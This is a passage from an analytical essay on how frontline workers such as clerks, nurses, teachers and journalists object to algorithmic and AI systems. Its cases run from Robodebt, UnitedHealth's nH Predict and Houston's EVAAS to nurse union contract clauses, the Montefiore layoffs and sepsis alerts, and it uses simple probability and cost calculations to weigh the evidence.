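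The government changed course only after two welfare recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department tried to end the first case, Masterton, by recalculating the debt as zero. But the government's lawyers suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior legal advisers, who confirmed in September that averaged pay data could not by itself establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data. It settled the second case, Amato, with a court declaration that such data was not enough to establish a debt. In 2020 it agreed to refund 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and to write off 1.751 billion dollars in debts.

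Taylor's warning was right but was not a catch by the tests set out earlier. She reported a real fault early, yet the commission's overview attributes the change of policy to the two court cases. The recipients' argument was no better than hers, but they made it in court, where the department could not answer it with a meeting and a letter.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff and a process for managers to review and respond to what they say. This should help where managers don't know about a fault, but probably less where they would rather not know. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people the Royal Commission referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, a problem that a better feedback process would not have solved.

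### Staying within one per cent

Staff at the American insurer UnitedHealth allegedly had strong reasons to follow the software nH Predict even when it conflicted with what they could see a patient needed. nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and has since renamed. UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide government-funded cover for older people.

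InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found internal documents setting clinical staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. According to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, a lawsuit by patients and their families draws on STAT's reporting to allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, whether or not patients needed more care. UnitedHealth has replied that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

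The reply and the reported target are compatible, because software can officially be a guide while a target makes it very hard to depart from. Suppose a case manager, who reviews patients' progress and decides when to question a longer stay, has 20 patients with projected stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in all. If the target applies to the whole caseload, 1 per cent allows 3.4 extra days. If one patient develops an infection and needs four more days, that exceeds the allowance, and the case manager can meet the target only by shortening somebody else's stay. If the target applies to each patient separately, the allowance is about four hours per patient.

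Such a target also corrupts the evidence about the tool. If staff keep stays close to the projections, the projections will look accurate even if patients needed longer. Checking whether they did would require information from after discharge, such as how many patients fell at home or went back to hospital.

These remain allegations, and the two sides are still gathering evidence in the lawsuit, which was filed in federal court in Minnesota in 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). UnitedHealth resisted handing over documents, but in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the patients' requests, in whole or in part, in six of seven categories (Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders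 UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The order covers internal records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment (Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The two sides spent part of the summer arguing over a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add. The patients' lawyers objected that the deadline for it had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth filed a revised answer to the complaint on 4 September. Documents from the case should eventually show whether the company punished medically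 justified departures from the tool. Until then, the reported target is better evidence of pressure on staff than of harm to patients.

### Polish job centres

Staff may leave an override unused even when no one threatens them. In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk entered a person's details and answers to a standard interview, and an algorithm assigned the profile. People in the third profile, whom the algorithm placed furthest from the job market, could get very little help. The clerk could change the assigned profile.

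Clerks at Polish job centres could override the category a computer assigned to an unemployed person, but they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, attributes the low figure to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the computer's choice was objective.

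A good algorithm alone is unlikely to explain why the clerks disagreed with it so rarely. More plausibly, many clerks never formed a separate opinion, or had one and kept it to themselves. If a clerk and an algorithm each choose the right profile 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in at least 18 cases out of 100. To disagree in fewer than 1 in 100, they would both have to be right more than 99 per cent of the time, or share nearly all their mistakes.

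It is unclear whether the unemployed lost out, because the clerks might have been no better than the hiring managers described earlier, who mostly made things worse when they overruled a test. But a check that people almost never use cannot provide much protection, and officials could still point to the clerk as the human in charge. As in Australia, the correction came through the law. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

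### What it costs to object

Other practitioners describe more elaborate versions of the time pressure that Polish clerks faced. Seven current and former nurses on Kaiser Permanente's advice lines told The Markup that managers criticise them or call them into performance meetings if they regularly spend more than 15 minutes on a call. Calls through an interpreter often take 30 minutes. One nurse, speaking anonymously, said she cut short her sympathy for a patient who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis and needed someone to talk to, because she feared a lower monthly score.

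The scores may also discourage nurses more directly from disagreeing with the software. Pa Vue, a call-centre nurse and union representative, said she had seen nurses lose points for following their professional opinion over the software's recommendations. If so, Kaiser's nurses can override the software but lose points each time they do, even when they are correct.

Kaiser disputes part of this account, saying it does not use average call time to assess performance or enforce limits on calls, and that people review the output of its monitoring tools. The nurses also had an interest in publicity, because they were about to begin contract talks in which AI was a likely issue. There is no proof that patients suffered. A 2024 request for state records turned up no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times. The nurses cannot tell whether patients were harmed, because their contact with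 a patient ends with the call. They never learn which of their doubts were justified, so it is hard for them to object effectively even if they are right.

Requiring approval also makes it harder to object. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center could not question the Epic sepsis model's results without a doctor's approval. The article also describes an early 2024 survey of about 2,300 registered nurses and members by the union National Nurses United. Besides the 40 per cent mentioned earlier who could not change predictions about patients, 29 per cent said they could not alter software-generated entries about wounds or pain in the record.

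The survey sampled union members, so its percentages may not hold for nurses in general. Two thirds of respondents said their assessment had at some point differed from a computer's. This is unsurprising and does not show which was right.

Requiring a doctor's approval before a nurse dismisses a sepsis warning could save a patient's life when the nurse is wrong, but getting approval takes her the same effort when she is right. If reaching a doctor takes 20 minutes and starting the sepsis protocol takes 10, a busy nurse will be tempted to start treatment she thinks is unnecessary. Allegheny County required approval only for dropping a flagged report, which similarly tilted decisions against dropping it.

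Fear of blame, which may partly explain why bail judges followed recommendations, adds to the pressure.

### Incidents that nobody reports

A survey in Switzerland gives some idea of how much goes unreported. In December 2024 researchers invited 20,245 physicians to answer questions about their electronic records, and 1,933 did so. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026) found that 398 of the respondents had experienced at least one incident in the previous four weeks that they thought put patients at risk. Of these physicians, 49.7 per cent had not formally reported it to an incident reporting system, the IT department or the vendor. Many had told a colleague or supervisor, but 17.6 per cent had told nobody.

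The survey covered record systems in general, not AI, though the largest category of incidents involved prescribing and alerts. Fewer than one in ten invited physicians took part, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The researchers also could not check whether the software was at fault. Still, respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own failure to report incidents.

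The kind of incident made a large difference. Multiplying the number of incidents by the share reported formally gives the last column:

| Type of incident | Incidents described | Reported formally | Formal reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, outages and slow systems | 61 | 70.5% | about 43 |
| Prescribing, orders and alerts | 97 | 45.4% | about 44 |
| Wrong patient selected | 65 | 36.9% | about 24 |
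| Confusing design | 84 | 29.7% | about 25 |

The physicians described more incidents caused by confusing design than by crashes, but a hospital that counted only formal reports would conclude that crashes were by far the bigger problem. Fear of blame may be part of the reason. A crash is clearly not the doctor's fault, but a doctor who orders a scan for the wrong patient because the last patient's file was still open may see it as a personal mistake, or expect others to. Confusing design also wears people down through small problems that hardly seem worth reporting.

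This affects the complaint counts discussed earlier, because faults in AI systems often resemble the mistakes physicians keep quiet about. To report the software, a practitioner who accepted its wrong recommendation must also admit their own error.

Some physicians had reported problems and heard nothing back, including one who had contacted both the incident reporting system and the software's support staff with "no response or improvement". Another described a "culture of silence" in which the hospital discouraged criticism of the system. Schwappach and colleagues also cite earlier research on contracts between vendors and hospitals that restrict clinicians from sharing information about faults, including screenshots.

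Unanswered reports probably lead to fewer reports. Suppose a report costs a nurse half an hour, and fixing the fault would save her ten hours over the next year. Reporting is worth her while if

p × b > c

where *p* is the chance that the report leads to a fix, *b* is what she would gain from it and *c* is what reporting costs her. Here she should report if she thinks the chance is better than 5 per cent. After three reports without an answer she may reasonably put it lower and stop, even though the fix would save her colleagues hundreds of hours. A manager who ignores reports can in this way produce silence without threatening anyone, and may then mistake the silence for satisfaction.

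The managers deserve some sympathy, since many complaints are mistaken and nobody can investigate them all. But Taylor's complaint would have been easy to check. Robodebt's managers could have taken 100 of the debts, asked the employers for fortnightly pay records, and counted how many turned out not to be owed. Compliance officers had done that kind of work for years.

Warnings also get lost on the way up, even when nobody means to suppress them. If a report has to pass through five people and each passes it on 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the top only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). If ten such reports travel by independent routes, the chance that at least one gets through is 98 per cent. But if all ten have to pass the same manager, whose career depends on the system's success, they may do no better than one.

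## Strikes, lawsuits and contracts: collective objection and self-interest

When a manager blocks every warning, staff can go around them by suing, striking or bargaining over a contract. A union can pay for lawyers and statisticians, which a ward nurse or a compliance officer could rarely do alone. But unions exist to protect their members' jobs and pay, so employers can reply that the objection is really about money. Fox News reported that during the New York nurses' strike of early 2026, an executive at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, accused the union of "putting their own self-interest before patient safety". The accusation was about the discipline of nurses who come to work drunk or high, but it is easy for employers to make the same charge when nurses object to software.

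### The argument from self-interest

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Practitioners who object to an AI system often stand to lose pay, status or a job if it stays.
2. People with something to lose are more likely to object to a system even when it works.
3. If people would object whether or not a system works, their objection is weak evidence that it is faulty.
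4. Their objections therefore deserve less trust than those of people with nothing at stake.

Professionals who object to AI often have a personal stake in the outcome, and unions do not hide this. In its case against virtual care, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) warns that seeing patients through a screen weakens the therapeutic relationship and that telehealth companies bring in low-wage nurses from non-union states. Its parent union, National Nurses United, wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead of buying AI, according to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). But some objectors have more reason to stay quiet. Colleen Taylor gained nothing by criticising Robodebt and put herself at risk by doing so.

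The second premise is also plausible, even for honest people, because people easily believe that a machine cannot do their job. But the same self-interest also gives them a reason to look for real faults. A teacher whose job depends on a score will examine it more closely than a colleague whose job does not.

The third premise is a matter of degree. By Bayes' rule, an objection multiplies the odds that a system is faulty by

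P(objection if faulty) / P(objection if sound)

Suppose one in five new systems has a serious fault. The table gives the chance of a fault after four kinds of practitioner object.

| Practitioner | Objects to faulty systems | Objects to sound systems | Chance of a fault after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Has a job at stake | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 20% |
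| Objects most to systems that work | 60% | 90% | 14% |

An objection is much weaker evidence of a fault when the objectors have a stake in the outcome, as the argument implies. In most cases it is still either neutral or slight evidence of a fault, but in the last row it is evidence against one. This could happen because software that does a nurse's job well threatens the job more than software that does it badly, so a union might fight hardest against the best systems.

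Even then, low trust is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it. If a check costs 10,000 dollars and an undetected fault would cost 200,000, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 5 per cent, as it does in all four rows. With one system in five faulty, the employer should check even if nobody objects. After the check, the objector's motives no longer matter, because the result is the same whoever asked for it.

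An objector's motives matter much less when others can examine the reason for the objection than when they have to take the objector's word. The advice-line nurses' claim that they lose points for disagreeing with Kaiser's software rests on their word. The UC Davis nurse who doubted that the BioButton could detect strokes early was a union representative, but others could check her argument without trusting her.

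Employers and vendors also have financial interests. Mills Rodrigo reports that Nvidia and Hippocratic AI have offered virtual nurses at $9 an hour, while registered nurses earn roughly $40. A hospital that discounts the union's warnings because nurses' wages are at stake should also discount the vendor's assurances, since the vendor has a financial stake too, and look for evidence independent of both.

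### Houston's teachers and their scores

Houston's teachers had a very strong personal interest in objecting to EVAAS, a statistical model. From 2007 the city's school district based bonuses partly on the model's scores, and it later used them to help decide whom to dismiss. In 2012 it set a goal of "exiting" 85 per cent of teachers whom the model rated ineffective. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and seven teachers sued the district in federal court in 2014.

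The software company SAS sells EVAAS, a value-added model meant to separate a teacher's contribution from the advantages that pupils bring. EVAAS predicts each pupil's score this year from earlier test scores, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and averages the differences over the teacher's pupils. If 25 pupils score an average of 57 when the model predicted an average of 60, the teacher's raw result is −3.

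Some of that gap will be luck, because pupils have good and bad days. Value-added models therefore commonly shrink the raw result towards the average teacher's. In a simple version, the estimate is

raw result × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where *n* is the number of pupils, σ is how widely pupils' scores spread around their predictions, and τ is how widely teachers' true effects spread around the average. With 25 pupils, σ = 12 and τ = 2, the multiplier is 0.41, so −3 becomes about −1.2. With 100 pupils it would become −2.2. EVAAS is considerably more elaborate. It uses several years of results and estimates the effects of many teachers together, so each teacher's score depends on other teachers' data.

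A teacher has good reason to want to check such a number. If the district's records wrongly included two pupils who had left the class, and each scored 20 points below the prediction, those two would lower the raw result by 1.6 points, more than half of the gap in the example. A mistake in the code could have the same effect, and the teacher could not detect it from their own records.

Houston's teachers could not check their scores because SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not disclose it even to the district. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores or hire anyone else to do so, and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The union's expert witness could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. The district also told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because correcting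 one would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on the district's request to end the case without a trial. Under the US Constitution, a teacher's continuing right to a job is a form of property, which the government cannot take away without a fair procedure. Smith held that a jury could find Houston's procedure unfair because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He did not order SAS to reveal its code. He reasoned that if a public agency's policy of basing dismissals on a secret formula is incompatible with a fair hearing, the remedy is to drop the policy and let the formula stay secret.

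The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions, but the Constitution lets governments use quite imprecise methods, and Smith thought EVAAS met that low standard. He also rejected their arguments that the system was too vague and treated teachers unequally. He did not decide whether any teacher's score was wrong or whether EVAAS measured teaching well. The district settled the unfair-procedure claim before trial in October 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

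The union's self-interest was almost irrelevant to the ruling, because the district itself admitted the most damaging facts. The lawsuit established that nobody outside SAS could check the scores, but it did not show that the scores were bad. Value-added models do seem to contain real information. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) found that pupils whose teachers had high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. That finding is an average over many teachers, so it is little evidence that one teacher's score is accurate, especially if the score was calculated from the wrong class list.

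It is also unclear how much the lawsuit changed, because Houston's school board had already failed to renew the SAS contract in a three-to-three vote in 2016. The settlement did add a safeguard by stopping the district from returning to unverifiable scores for dismissals. But if the scores had been mostly accurate, some pupils may have kept weaker teachers as a result.

### A coding error in Washington

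Houston's teachers feared mistakes that they could not see, and such mistakes had already happened in Washington, D.C. The school system there hired the research firm Mathematica to calculate the value-added scores it used in teacher evaluations. In December 2013 the school system disclosed that a programming mistake had produced wrong evaluations for 44 teachers in the previous school year, about one in ten of those with value-added scores. It had dismissed one of them because of the mistake, and promised to reinstate that teacher.

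Mathematica found the fault in its own code after the evaluations had taken effect. Washington's teachers had been criticising value-added scores for years and were right that the calculations could go wrong, but finding this mistake required access to the program. Their general opposition to the scores gave nobody a reason to examine the faulty code.

Of the 44 incorrect ratings, half were too low and half were too high. Relying on self-interest to find errors is a weak check here, because teachers with undeserved high scores have no reason to complain, even if they suspect a mistake. If every underrated teacher had objected and won a correction, half of the errors would have remained, whereas an audit of the code would have found them all.

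### What nurses have bargained for

Most nurses do not receive a score that could get them fired, so they have less to take to court and have turned to their contracts instead. The clauses they have sought on AI fall into four main types. A notice clause requires the employer to tell the union about a new system. A consultation clause requires it to discuss the system and hear objections, while a consent clause lets the union veto the system. A job protection clause restricts cuts to posts or staffing levels, however well the software works. Some contracts also let individual nurses override a system's output.

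At a minimum, a union can ask for notice of new technology. A June 2025 proposal in bargaining at Kaleida Health, a hospital group in western New York, would have required the employer to announce any "major new proposed technological change". According to 1199SEIU's *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025), it would also have given the unions reasonable access to staff who understood the technology. This access matters because notice is of little use to people who cannot find out what the system does.

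Consultation on AI varies widely in how much influence it gives workers. Harvard University's draft *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered to its unionised academic workers, is at the weak end. It let the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and let the union raise concerns at a committee. Kaiser Permanente's 2025 agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff, goes much further. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes a national task force of five union and five management members that hears about planned systems, discusses concerns and makes recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers are also meant to suggest problems that technology might solve.

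The two sides at Kaiser spent more than 150 hours on AI and disagreed mainly about timing. The unions wanted to take part from the moment someone defines the problem a system is meant to solve. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because some plans are confidential and many parts of the organisation buy their own technology. The agreement left the task force to work out how to involve the unions early. Kochan and colleagues call the deal a landmark but stress that most of the work of carrying it out lies ahead. Kochan is not a detached judge of the deal, because he had presented his own framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks.

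Their account is also useful because the negotiators listed patient care, job quality and security, the speed of innovation, and fair process as separate interests, and discussed each openly. A nurse who can say that she fears for her job has less need to present that fear as a safety problem. This makes safety complaints easier to tell apart from fears about jobs, though whether it makes them more reliable is an open question.

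Few contracts require a union's consent before an employer uses AI. Nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, settled a contract in 2024, during Hurricane Helene, when the hospital had lost power for several days and staff were keeping records on paper. According to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*, National Nurses United says that the contract bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval. The hospital did not comment. Hannah Drummond, the chief nurse representative, said that relying on generative AI during the storm would have been disastrous. Her point is a good argument for keeping a backup and practising with it, but a weaker one for a veto, since electronic records also fail in a power cut and few nurses would ban them.

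A veto over AI also requires a way to tell when AI has been introduced. Epic already includes AI in its record software. Drummond said hospitals can opt out of it, but a new feature in an existing product is easier to overlook than a new machine on the ward.

The largest test of bargaining power was in New York, where nearly 15,000 nurses walked out at Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian on 12 January 2026. The dispute covered pay, staffing, health benefits and violence at work, as well as AI. Healthbeat's *Nurses’ union, Mount Sinai and Montefiore reach tentative agreement to end strike* (2026) reports that the three systems spent about $100 million in total on temporary nurses. Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai approved new contracts in February and returned to work by mid-month. NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses first rejected a deal, then ended their strike on 21 February,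 after 41 days. AJMC (2026) reports that all three systems' contracts include AI safeguards.

The safeguards differ between hospitals. Mount Sinai Hospital agreed to use AI to support nurses and to notify the union before introducing technology that affects their practice. Montefiore agreed that nurses could use clinical judgment to override AI-generated decisions about patient care (Armstrong & Getty, *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike*, 2026). National Nurses United had long demanded this right "without the threat of discipline or discharge" (National Nurses United). Montefiore also agreed to meet the union if AI reduced staffing.

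The idea spread beyond New York. In June nurses at Munson Hospital in Traverse City, Michigan, reached a tentative deal that the Michigan Nurses Association said included "guardrails around AI and technology". The hospital had not yet bought any AI note-taking or diagnostic tools for nurses, so the nurses were bargaining over risks rather than faults they had seen. James Walker, a nurse on the bargaining committee, told Interlochen Public Radio that if a blood pressure cuff is on wrongly and the reading goes straight into the record, software may base a decision on a false number (*As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital*, 2026). The hospital could test for that before buying any tools. The union's president, Laura Nilsson, expressed both motives, saying that nurses did not want technology to replace their judgment and "We don't want it to take jobs."

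About 1,500 nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh voted 99 per cent in favour of authorising a strike, then ratified a contract on 26 October. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. It also raises pay by nearly 16 per cent on average. The hospital's owner welcomed the deal in a statement that discussed pay and benefits but did not mention AI.

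| Agreement | Main type of AI protection |
|---|---|
| Mission Hospital, 2024 | Consent, according to the union |
| Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance, 2025 | Notice and consultation |
| Mount Sinai Hospital, 2026 | Notice |
| Montefiore, 2026 | Override, and consultation if AI cuts staffing or harms care |
| Munson Hospital, 2026 | "Guardrails" |
| Allegheny General, 2026 | Job protection (staffing ratios) and clinical judgment |

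Bargaining tends to mix safety with money because the two sides settle everything at once. A union may give up an AI clause for a bigger raise even if it thinks the system is dangerous, or press a safety demand it cares little about so that it has something to trade away. The final wording is therefore a better guide to each side's priorities and strength than to whether any software was faulty. No published account of these negotiations identifies a specific fault that a clause has corrected. The clauses might still help catch faults later, but that depends on whether employers have to follow them when doing so is expensive.

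### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

That question arose over Montefiore's clause within months. The hospital's 12 utilization-review nurses read patients' charts, made the case to insurers for the care doctors had ordered, and appealed when insurers refused to pay. When they returned from the strike in February, the hospital had them use a tool from Datavant, a health data company, to send records to insurers. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, told the news outlet Prism that she and her colleagues thought the tool was there to clear the backlog from the strike (republished by The Real News Network, 2026). After the backlog was gone, managers told them to keep using it.

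On 6 May a union representative told the nurses that the hospital planned to eliminate their posts. In letters dated 28 May, the hospital gave them 45 days' notice and promised to look for suitable alternatives, but did not guarantee any. The layoffs took effect on 12 July, TechSpot reported, about five months after the nurses returned to work under their new contract.

The union says Montefiore replaced experienced nurses with AI and broke the contract by failing to discuss it first. The hospital called this "inaccurate and misleading". In *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, it told the Bronx Times that Datavant's product was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", and that the hospital was always investing in technology for patients' benefit. Ajita Mathew, another Montefiore nurse, said managers had told staff that Datavant was not actually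 AI and that someone would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart to send them to the insurer. The nurses were unsure whether a nurse or a machine would do this.

Whether the technology is labelled AI matters because of a clause in the nurses' contract. *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026) quotes the clause as applying "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing, or if AI interferes with nurses' ability to care for patients. Montefiore must then meet the union to "avoid those impacts". The nurses say no such meeting took place, so they have filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract. Hughes reports that Montefiore's executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses for the work, so the clause may not apply.

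That defence is awkward for the hospital because Datavant's website describes its product as an AI platform. It also reveals a flaw in the clause. If the duty to meet depends on whether a contractor uses AI, an employer has a reason not to ask. A clause covering any new technology or outsourcing that reduces staff would have avoided this problem.

Even if the clause applies, it does not clearly forbid the layoffs. It requires a meeting aimed at avoiding them, and the two sides could meet and fail to agree. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) argues in *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* that the layoffs prove the contract contained no meaningful protection. The site is hostile to the union's leadership, and its verdict is premature while the grievance continues. But the clause did not keep the nurses in their posts during the dispute.

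The right to override did not help either, because it does not protect nurses from being replaced by software. A nurse can override a system's decision only if she still has a job that lets her see it. Once Montefiore had removed all 12 reviewers, they could no longer apply their clinical judgment, whatever the contract allowed.

Montefiore's contract treats understaffing very differently from AI. Nurses who work on understaffed units can go to arbitration and win money. Mount Sinai has paid millions of dollars under similar terms, according to Healthbeat. In July a court upheld a $275,000 award against New York-Presbyterian, the third hospital system in the strike (Human Resources Director, *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian*, 2026). Understaffing clauses are easier to enforce than AI clauses, partly because anyone can count the nurses on a shift,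 while people can dispute whether a product is AI and whether it caused a layoff.

The nurses' warnings about patients should be judged separately from their claim to the jobs. Shuler said that most cases were complex and did not fit a template, and Mathew predicted that the machine would get the complicated ones wrong. This is plausible, and a weak appeal can leave a patient without approved treatment. But the nurses have an obvious stake in the prediction, and neither side has published figures on what happened after the change. Montefiore could settle much of the matter by comparing how often insurers refused payment, and how often appeals succeeded, for similar cases before and after July. If those rates held steady, the main loss would be 12 jobs. The union is entitled to fight for them, but their loss is not evidence that the software is unsafe.

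Some of the other objections are weaker. NYSNA criticized Datavant for its partnerships with Palantir, a contractor for the US immigration authorities, and suggested that patients' immigration status might be at risk. The Bronx Times could not confirm a direct connection, and the hospital denied that the program had one. The nurses also pointed to a settlement over a Datavant data breach. The Bronx Times reported the amount as $900 million and the World Socialist Web Site as $900,000. The smaller figure is much more plausible for a breach of company email.

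Shuler's demands, in NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), show how concern for patients can be separated from concern for jobs. She wanted Montefiore to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review, use AI as support, and meet with the people who do the work. Keeping a nurse on the final review directly addresses the danger to patients, and the hospital could have agreed to it while still cutting some posts. Stopping all the layoffs would protect patients only if fewer reviewers meant worse reviews.

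### An arbitrator's ruling at Politico

Journalists at the news organisation Politico have obtained a ruling on an AI clause in their contract. They are not frontline professionals in the sense used here, but their case shows what a contract can do when disputes under it are decided by someone with no stake in the outcome. Their union's 2024 contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice of AI that would materially affect their work, and a chance to bargain over it. It also required human oversight and compliance with the newsroom's ethical standards when Politico used AI to gather news.

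The union brought a case over two products. One published live AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. The other, built with the company Capitol AI, wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. The journalists had an interest in keeping such work for themselves, but they also brought evidence that others could examine. The summaries used language that Politico's style rules barred. When asked about made-up lobbying groups, including a league of left-handed plumbers, the report tool confidently described their activities.

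Politico argued that staff outside the newsroom had built the report writer, so the newsroom's standards did not cover it. In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union on both products, finding that Politico had failed to give the required notice and had published AI output without adequate human oversight. The arbitrator left the remedy for later.

The arbitrator did not need to trust the journalists, because each side could present evidence and challenge the other's. The contract also gave the arbitrator a specific number of days and editorial standards Politico had written itself to apply. Montefiore's duty to meet and "avoid those impacts" is much vaguer. But the Politico ruling is poor evidence about today's AI, since both products dated from 2024 and models have improved enormously.

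The ruling was also slow, coming about 15 months after the first AI summaries appeared. Montefiore's nurses lost their posts 45 days after the hospital wrote to them, so an equally slow ruling in their favour would come long after the hospital had reorganised the work without them.

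## What slower adoption costs

Waiting 15 months for a ruling is hard on workers. Objections can also hurt patients, pupils and clients by delaying a system that would have helped them.

The cost of delay is the benefit that a sound system would have given while it was unused, less the harm that a faulty one would have done. Before anyone knows whether the system is sound, the expected cost is

d × [p × B − (1 − p) × H]

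where *d* is the length of the delay in months, *p* is the chance that the system is sound, *B* is the monthly benefit if it is and *H* is the monthly harm if it isn't. Suppose a sound warning system would prevent 2 serious complications a month in a hospital, and a faulty one would cause 3 by distracting the staff. If the hospital is 80 per cent sure that the system is sound, a six-month delay costs 6 complications on average. If it is only 50 per cent sure, the same delay prevents 3.

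The result also depends on what the hospital does while it waits. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure, and a fault would otherwise stay hidden for two years from today. If the hospital spends the six months testing the system, and drops it if it proves faulty, it avoids all two years of harm. On average, that prevents 14.4 complications while waiting causes 9.6, so the delay now does more good than harm.

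Estimating *B* and *H* requires comparing outcomes, such as deaths, injuries or exam results, between people whose cases staff handled with the system and similar people whose cases they handled without it. Adoption rates can't replace this comparison, because staff who rarely use a system may be ignoring something valuable or something useless. Override rates can also mislead, as they did with the kidney disease alert described earlier.

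### Sepsis alerts that waited

TREWS is a machine-learning system that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals, where 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, later confirmation would lead to about one extra death for every 30 patients.

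But nobody randomly assigned patients to have their alerts confirmed promptly or late. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a care team may be slow to respond to an alert because it is small or overwhelmed, and that this strain on the team could harm patients with or without an alert.

This alone can produce a large difference. Suppose 500 patients arrive on well-staffed shifts, where staff confirm 90 per cent of alerts promptly and 14 per cent of patients die. Another 500 arrive on overstretched shifts, where staff confirm 30 per cent promptly and 20 per cent of patients die. Suppose also that the alerts have no effect on deaths. Among patients whose alerts are confirmed promptly, 15.5 per cent will die, compared with 19.3 per cent of the others, because most prompt confirmations happen on the well-staffed shifts. Adams told Freethink that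 the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible, which should remove some of this bias. It may not have removed all of it, since patient records often contain little about how rushed a shift was.

Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so even with perfect adjustment, the 3.3-point difference would measure the benefit of responding sooner, not the benefit of having TREWS at all. Without TREWS, doctors would still diagnose many of these patients themselves, some just as early.

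Randomised trials can avoid both problems, but they are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care, only three of which had evaluated the alerts' effects in practice. One was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care. By three hours the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points.

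Giving antibiotics sooner should save some lives, so patients would probably lose some benefit if a hospital turned down an alert like the Thai one. They would have lost much less if it had turned down the Epic sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases in Michigan.

### A risk score that social workers could ignore

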